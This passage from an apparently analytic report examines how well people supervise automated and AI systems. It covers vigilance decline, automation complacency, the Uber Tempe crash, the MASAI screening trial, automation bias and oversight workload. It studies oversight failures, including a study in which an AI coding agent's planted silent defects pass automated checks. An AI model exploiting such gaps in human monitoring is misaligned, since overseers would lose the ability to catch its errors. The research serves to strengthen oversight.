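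The clock test may exaggerate how quickly the radiologist's performance would decline, because a double jump was over in a moment, while a mammogram stays on the screen until she closes it. In another way the test was easier than her job, because about one step in 150 was a double jump, and only about one image in 1,700 shows cancer if there are six cancers in 10,000 images. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to the brief summary of this research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

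### Complacency in a flight simulator

Mackworth's volunteers only had to monitor, but in 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people who had other tasks to do at the same time. Their 40 participants used a simple flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

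People caught about a third of the failures with the constant routine and about four-fifths with the varying one. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently with either routine.

So the people who missed failures were able to see them, but had stopped looking because their other tasks needed attention and the routine seemed steady. A radiologist with a full clinic is in much the same position, and her software is far more reliable than the simulator's routine, which at its best missed one malfunction in eight. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) use the term "automation conundrum" for the resulting problem, in which better automation makes its supervisor less watchful and so less able to step in when it fails.

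### Does more automation make failures worse?

If reliability makes people less watchful, automating more of the task might too. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. They tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical).

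More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. For the screening service, this is a reason to let the software mark images freely but to be careful about letting it choose who gets a normal letter.

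All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals, and had data from nuclear control-room simulators to check this. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their main test, which analysed how licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness rose.

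*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by the same researchers, described three other simulator studies. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and the operators helped when something failed. Process experts identified 17 episodes in the records in which a crew had probably lost track of what was happening, but the expected drop in performance did not appear. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming the response to failures, but the participants were mostly engineers working alone, so it is weak evidence about crews. In the third, the researchers tried to score six realistic scenarios by their level of automation and found that they could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used.

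Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the 2020 study had tested something else. The failure in it was a valve that did not close. The computer that supported the crew kept working, and good support may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that:

- the measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were;
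- only eight crews worked in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference;
- the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off;
- the operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

Endsley (2024) also rejects Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion because of problems with the methodology. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open.

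Wickens and colleagues are right that a crew that copes with a stuck valve while its computer works properly has not shown that it would notice the computer skipping a step. But the 2014 analysis is not a close match for supervising AI either. Its main measure of failure was a complete breakdown, which is hard to overlook, whereas screening software that misses a cancer keeps running normally. The control-room studies are good evidence against assuming that professionals cope less well with problems whenever automation increases, but neither they nor the 2014 analysis shows much about how often professionals catch a wrong answer that looks normal.

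### When the AI's error looks like success

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied that problem directly. Their 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was either correct, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that made the checks fail. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did, their heart rate and their confidence.

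Participants readily noticed the failures that the checks flagged. They found and fixed the silent defect in only 10 of 36 tasks the first time and 18 of 35 the second, yet many were confident anyway. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after one, but only 1 of 11 a task later. With numbers this small, chance or the difficulty of particular tasks may have contributed.

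These defects were common, and the sessions did not resemble a two-hour watch, so boredom cannot be the whole explanation. The participants were looking at the code, but many did not know what to look for, and rest breaks would not have helped them much. *Looks Fine to Me* also includes interviews with 12 regular users of AI. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

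The older findings may not fully apply to generative AI tools. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that these tools can automate all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to acting, and that nobody yet knows whether this weakens or strengthens the classical effects.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe the supervisor's task with signal detection theory, which separates what people can perceive from how readily they report it. *Sensitivity* is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the *response threshold* is how suspicious she has to be before she objects. The *base rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity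 and threshold. For example, a better image may raise her sensitivity, and having to fill in a form after every objection may raise her threshold.

Suppose the radiologist reviews all 10,000 cleared images in a bad year, when ten of them contain a cancer instead of the expected six. If she catches 70% of the errors and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions, she makes 7 correct objections and about 500 mistaken ones (5% of 9,990). Only about one in 72 of her objections is correct.

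She can change her threshold without getting any better at reading images. In the usual version of the theory, sensitivity is the *z*-score of the share of errors she catches minus the *z*-score of the share of correct decisions she objects to. Here it is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. The table keeps sensitivity at that value and changes only the threshold.

| Correct decisions she objects to | Errors caught, out of 10 | Mistaken objections | Objections that are right |
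|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 | 100 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 7.0 | 500 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 9.1 | 1,998 | 0.5% |

Greater sensitivity helps only somewhat. If training and better displays raised it to 3.17, a very large improvement, she could catch eight of the ten errors while objecting to 1% of the correct decisions, but 100 of her 108 objections would still be mistaken.

The response to an objection therefore matters as much as detection. If each objection reverses the software's decision and the woman is recalled, the service recalls 500 healthy women to find seven cancers, on top of its present 640 recalls a year. If an objection only delays the letter until two colleagues have read the image, the objections add 1,014 readings. These take about 17 hours at the guideline pace, compared with 167 hours for the first reading of all 10,000 images. The 5% threshold is worthwhile if the benefit of catching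 one cancer is more than 71 times the harm of a mistaken objection. That seems likely if a mistaken objection leads only to extra readings, but is much less obvious if it leads to a recall.

The colleagues also have to take objections seriously, even though 71 out of 72 are false alarms. A manager who counts false alarms as the radiologist's mistakes will teach her to object less. If she moved to the 1% threshold, the log would look much better, but she would miss nearly three more cancers.

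Her threshold may drift that way without any pressure from managers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, even though the researchers had told everyone the proportion. The share missed fell as cancerous cells became more common. The errors in the radiologist's cleared pile are a hundred times rarer than cancerous cells were at 10%. Calling doubtful cells healthy when cancer is rare is a rational way to reduce the total number of mistakes, but a bad one if a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. A majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did, because most students missed the typical one.

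The kind of errors a system makes may also influence how closely people check it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants' ratings of the software depended strongly on whether it had made no mistakes, a plausible miss or an implausible one. A supervisor could therefore be lenient about misses that look excusable but are just as dangerous as those that don't.

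The arithmetic also depends on agreement about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the software provider's standard. But inviting one more woman would remove the gap, and the supervisor may reasonably think that it means nothing. Nobody can calculate her sensitivity until someone decides whether she is right. In cancer screening, there is a correct answer about whether a cancer was missed, though it may take a year to find out.

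### The crash in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a job that combined most of these problems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the job in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She had to watch both the road and the software, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. In an emergency she had to take over, because Uber had programmed the software to hold back its own braking and leave the response to her.

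The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators could drive for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, although Uber recommended one every two and a half hours.

When she began training, each car carried two people, one watching the road and one taking notes. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both tasks to a single operator, which let it run more cars. It reasoned that the new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both. But the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no partner who might have noticed the pedestrian or told her to put her phone away.

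A camera in the car recorded the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using a phone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

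On the night of the crash, the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

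The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green (not the Green who reviewed oversight policies) argues that the board should not have put the operator first, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful runs. That goes a little too far. Mackworth's results do not show that long monitoring makes a person stream a television show, and many operators presumably did not. But Green's order is better for judging the design of the job, because Uber knew from its own recordings that operators used their phones and still made one person's attention the last protection against a collision.

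After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path with the automatic braking that Uber had disabled. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's braking on and put a second person back in the car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The board thought this began to address the problem, but it had no figures on how much less often drivers looked away.

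### What helps?

**Planted errors.** Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener whether she caught them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors in AI output in the same way, and calls them canaries. Field evidence supports a similar method. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The contests mix images that need labels with images whose answers the platform already knows, and participants get feedback on the known images. In the experiment, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

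The improvement from balanced feedback came with a shift from misses towards false alarms, as expected if people had lowered their threshold. A service that plants errors should therefore prepare for more objections. Planted errors also let it measure detection rates with a precision that rare real errors don't allow. If the radiologist catches 70 of 100 planted cancers, her true detection rate probably lies between 60% and 78%. If she catches four of a year's six real ones, it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The planted images have to look like current ones, or she will learn to recognise the tests. The system must never send a letter about them.

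Shorter spells on watch, such as Mackworth's half-hour rotation, have good experimental support for limiting the decline in detection during a watch. They don't help with the 15% of signals that people missed when they were fresh, or with a high threshold for reporting one. The 1993 simulator results suggest that the other work a supervisor has to do while monitoring matters more than how many hours she monitors. For the screening service, half an hour a day without phone calls or other patients would probably be better than a long afternoon of interruptions.

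**Active tasks.** In 1996, Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua used the flight simulation again and had some participants manage the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Those participants caught more of the automation's failures once it was running again. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, finds that automation which shifts tasks between person and machine reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. The task has to return the supervisor's attention to what she is supervising. Tagging events on a tablet kept Uber's operators busy but took their eyes off the road.

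**Requests for human help.** People in *Looks Fine to Me* dealt well with obvious failures, so software that requests help when its confidence is low could relieve supervisors of most of the monitoring. It will not request help with errors it makes at high confidence, so how well this works depends on whether its confidence is low in the cases it would get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

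The supervisor also needs time to respond. In Tempe, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a cyclist. A designer could have made these changes trigger an alarm, which would have given the operator up to five seconds. But Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they could take over a car. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that it can take ten minutes to notice, understand and act correctly in an industrial crisis. Asking a supervisor to step in therefore works far better for a letter that can wait until the next day than for a car travelling at 45 mph.

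Planted errors seem the best of these measures to start with, because they also show whether the others are working. None of the measures has been tested on professionals who supervise a highly reliable AI system for months.

### A study that could settle it

Such a test would need qualified people doing their normal work with software that occasionally makes silent mistakes. Researchers would plant the mistakes so that they knew the right answers and could prevent any harm. They would randomly assign supervisors to different job designs, such as long or short spells, with or without feedback on planted errors. They would also vary whether the software only marks a problem or also chooses the action, because Wickens and colleagues expect the trouble to start when it chooses the action. The study would have to run for months and count mistaken objections as well as errors caught. If professionals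 caught as many silent errors when the software chose the action as when it only marked a problem, Jamieson and Skraaning would have the evidence that their control-room study could not provide.

The main obstacle is the size of the study needed. Researchers need about 93 errors under each design to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a design in which people catch 70% of errors and one in which they catch 50%. They need more if a few supervisors account for most of the errors. They cannot plant errors more often, because the errors would no longer be rare. At one error per 1,000 decisions, each design requires about 93,000 decisions. The hypothetical screening service clears 10,000 images a year and would need more than nine years for each design, so only a national programme or a large group of hospitals could run the study in a reasonable time.

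## Does adding a person to the decision improve it?

A supervisor can catch some of a machine's errors and still make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. To find out whether supervision helps, researchers have to compare the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Many studies don't test the machine alone, so they can show whether software helps a doctor but not whether adding a doctor improves on the software's decisions. A hospital needs to know the latter before it creates a supervising job.

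### Experiments up to 2023

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. On decision tasks, the combination performed 0.27 worse than the better of the two.

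The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Across all the experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

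These averages favour the first view, which gives each task to whoever does it better. They are discouraging for supervision, since organisations often automate a decision because the machine is more accurate. But the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so almost none used the language models that doctors have now. In nearly all of them, the machine advised and the person decided. The meta-analysis therefore couldn't show how well people would do with later models or a different division of the work.

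### Doctors with language models

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

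The group's earlier trial, which tested diagnosis with 50 doctors, had a worse result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors could use the chatbot however they liked, and evidently many did not get its full benefit.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a more carefully designed exchange between clinicians and an AI system. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but this was not reliably different from either combined score.

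| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors with a chatbot | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians with a structured exchange | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85% |

The last two rows give some support to the second view, because the clinicians gained more when someone had designed how they and the AI would work together. The trials used different cases, though, so their results are only roughly comparable. Doctors with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of the three trials. That may be partly because a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would normally have to get from the patient, so much of the doctor's work is done before the AI is used. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a stronger model leaves fewer errors for a doctor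 to correct.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how incorrect AI advice affects diagnosis. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received correct advice on six cases and scored 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six and scored 73%. This shows that a course on AI is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, as people who hold the fourth view would expect. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the second half would have done better unaided.

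### The MASAI trial

The largest trial of doctors with AI is MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On examinations that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to read the images before turning the marks on. The software flagged roughly the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless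 the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
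|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial required the rate of interval cancers to be at most 20% higher with AI. It was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported arrangement passed. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives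 the range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared there afterwards, which is also odd. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of early cancer did not increase. But Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

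### A new way of working, not only a new tool

MASAI changed several things at once. Most examinations lost their second reader, readers knew the software's score for each examination, the software sorted the examinations into separate lists, and the riskiest ones came with an instruction to recall. The software never processed the comparison group's images, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks, the scores or the sorting.

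Showing the scores was a deliberate attempt to influence the radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, expected that readers who knew cancer was rare in one group of scans and common in another would raise few false alarms in the first and miss few cancers in the second. In signal detection theory, this means they wanted the score to raise each reader's threshold for the first group and lower it for the second. Other designers treat any influence of the machine on the reader as a danger.

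The radiologists may also have learned to work with the software. After about 80,000 women had been screened, the AI group had found 20% more cancers than the comparison group, and by the end it had found 29% more. Subtracting the earlier figures from the final ones gives roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the remaining women in the AI group and 4.6 in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that practice and growing trust could explain the increase, but chance may also have contributed, because the figures for the remaining women are based on only about 150 cancers.

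All this fits the second view well. The good results came from the whole arrangement, and MASAI didn't test what happens if a hospital buys the same software but keeps two readers for everything, or shows the marks first. Experience matters too, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had read screening images for more than five years.

The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so comparing its groups can't show whether the radiologists were necessary. *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, in The Straits Times, quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". That is true, but no result from this trial could have supported replacing them.

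The results for each score give a better idea of what the radiologists added. Lång and colleagues report these for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

- Scores of 1 to 7: 30,464 women, and six cancers found. At 50 examinations an hour, the average pace that Lång and colleagues assume, one reader would need about 100 hours to find each cancer.
- Scores of 8 and 9: 6,351 women, and 30 cancers found.
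- A score of 10: 2,875 women, and 208 cancers found, or one in every 14 women.

The software flagged the 490 women with the highest risk scores for likely recall. The radiologists made a large difference here by recalling only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought in another 301 women, most of them needlessly, and raised the AI group's total recalls by about a third.

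Radiologists added very little for images with the lowest scores. If the software alone had cleared everyone who scored 1 to 7, 238 cancers would have been found in the group instead of 244, still well above the 203 in the comparison group at that point. Radiologists would have had about 80% fewer readings than under double reading, instead of 44% fewer. This estimate is rough because a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, so there may have been more than six cancers to find. Still, it supports the first view's rule of sending each case to the person or software likely to do better with it, and it suggests that how much a person helps varies between images in the same clinic.

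Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone, though two radiologists still made the final decision on recall even when AI was the only reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and that the AI's score could send an examination to joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. Among about 55,000 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, two radiologists with AI found 269, and AI as the only reader found 246. According to AuntMinnie, replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false alarms.

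### Radiologists who used the advice badly

Laboratory results have been much less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

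The 180 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, had nearly the opposite problem. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as independent evidence, although they and the AI were often responding to the same features of the image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded, in line with the first view, that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and few to a person with AI advice.

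One reason radiologists did so badly in the laboratory and so well in Sweden is that the advice they received in the laboratory was wrong more often. Suppose that good advice raises a reader's accuracy by 5 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 40. She gains overall if fewer than one in nine pieces of advice is bad. An experimenter who plants many errors in order to study them will therefore find that advice does harm, even though the same reader may benefit from it in a clinic with accurate software. The Swedish radiologists also had consensus meetings for difficult cases and could find out what happened to the women they recalled.

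The laboratory results still matter because they show what would happen to the women whose images the software gets wrong, who aren't helped by an improvement in the average. If the software began to fail more often, it would go from improving the accuracy of a reader who had learned to follow it to reducing it, and she wouldn't notice any change in her own work.

### Judging first

Several features of the work could change these results, most obviously whether the person decides before seeing the AI's answer. In Everett's trial, the order made no reliable difference, though the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored slightly higher. As a compromise, MASAI showed the AI's score from the start but hid its marks until later.

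Whether a person should see the software's score before making her own judgment probably depends on her job. If it is to find as many cancers as possible with good software, seeing the score first may help her. If it is to catch the software's errors, she needs to form her own opinion before the score can influence it. Judging first also leaves a record of her initial opinion, so the service can check whether she changes her mind for good reasons.

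### Explanations and prompts to think

Explaining an AI's output has done little to improve people's decisions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had trouble breathing. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. A good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with highlighting. The highlighting often marked parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and clinicians still followed the model. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no reliable difference across their experiments. These results support Dettling's argument, from the second view, that an explanation is a poor substitute for an active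 role.

Making people think first works better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. This is a problem for the third view, because a service that lets its staff choose the most pleasant screen may lose the one that makes them check the advice.

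### Time pressure and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments, at the Wharton School and online, using seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each puzzle.

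In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it about half the time, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it four times out of five. They were nearly 12 percentage points more confident than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

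The four-in-five figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. These puzzles are designed to prompt one particular mistake, so many participants would have given the same wrong answer without any help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much thought a person gave to an answer before accepting it. The chatbot helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong, so the average score with it was about 51%, slightly better than people alone and about the same as the chatbot alone.

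The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Among those who used the chatbot regularly, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. A hurried worker can therefore look competent while the AI is right, so a manager could easily conclude that the worker doesn't need more time.

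In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. This is some of the best evidence in this research for the third view, because feedback and incentives are features of the job rather than of the software. But Shaw and Nave changed both together, so we can't tell which one mattered. These participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time didn't help them.

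The participants were not doctors, and no hospital would buy software this unreliable. Immediate feedback is also hard to provide in screening. The experiments are better evidence of what people do by default than of how much harm a radiologist would do.

### What only the person knows

A person can improve on a more accurate machine if she has information it lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, the patient's clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, although the AI's predictions did not. In MASAI, which took place in real screening, radiologists made 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9, including 114 because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump. Symptoms accounted for only 11 of the 416 recalls among women who scored 10.

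About a quarter of the recalls in the lower-scoring group came from something the software could not detect. The second view's method found the same gap in the hypothetical service, where a woman with a lump got a letter saying her result was normal. This gap also weakens the case for letting software clear the low scores by itself, unless the service has another way to act on what women say. A tick box may be enough for that, in which case the service needs someone to listen to the woman more than it needs a second look at her mammogram.

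### Trials that could settle it

Researchers could randomise how work is divided between people and software. In breast screening, they could assign some women to two radiologists, some to MASAI's arrangement, and some to a version in which software clears the images with the lowest scores and people read the rest. For a fourth group, the software would make every decision. To protect the women in that group, the software could record its decision first, and radiologists could then read the images before any result went out.

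A trial of removing the readers from low-score examinations would probably need several hundred thousand women with low scores in each group. MASAI's readers found about one cancer in every 5,000 such women, so removing the readers from 50,000 of these examinations might add about ten interval cancers. MASAI's entire AI group had 82 interval cancers, and chance alone can change a number like that by ten. The trial would also take years, and the software would change in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of MASAI's software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI support, which leaves fewer places where double reading is still normal.

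A cheaper first step would be to run newer software on the comparison group's mammograms, since Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images for this kind of reanalysis. This would show how many of the 93 interval cancers the software would have flagged, but not whether a radiologist would have accepted those flags.

Trials of diagnosis with language models could be much smaller and faster. Doctors should question and examine real patients, and the errors should be ones the model makes on its own. The trials would compare doctors working alone, doctors who judge before seeing the model's answer, doctors who judge after seeing it, and the model working alone from the same notes. If the model alone still did best, the case for having doctors check every diagnosis would be weak, and their time would be better spent gathering the facts. If the doctors who judged first did best, hospitals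 would have a reason to pay for the extra minutes that takes.

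## How many systems or cases one person can supervise

A doctor who forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's output needs extra minutes for each case, so she can supervise fewer cases in a day. Employers usually want each person to supervise more cases, because much of the saving from automation comes from having one person cover work that used to occupy several. To find the limit, they have to measure how hard supervisors are working and at what point errors increase.

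### Measuring workload

The best-known measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they did. Suppose a supervisor's ratings are 80, 10, 70, 60, 40 and 40. The plain average is 50, which sounds moderate only because sitting at a screen is so physically undemanding. The original version reduces this problem by asking people which item in each possible pair mattered more to the task, then weighting the ratings accordingly.

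Researchers can also record the share of time a person is busy. Software logs make this easy, but time spent studying a map without touching the controls is recorded as idle. A third method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. The extra task adds to the person's workload, so this method suits a simulator better than a live control room.

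Activity logs and people's own reports of their workload can differ. People who watch a screen for rare signals are busy for only a small part of the time, but they often report a high workload because staying alert is tiring. A manager who looked only at the logs might give them more screens.

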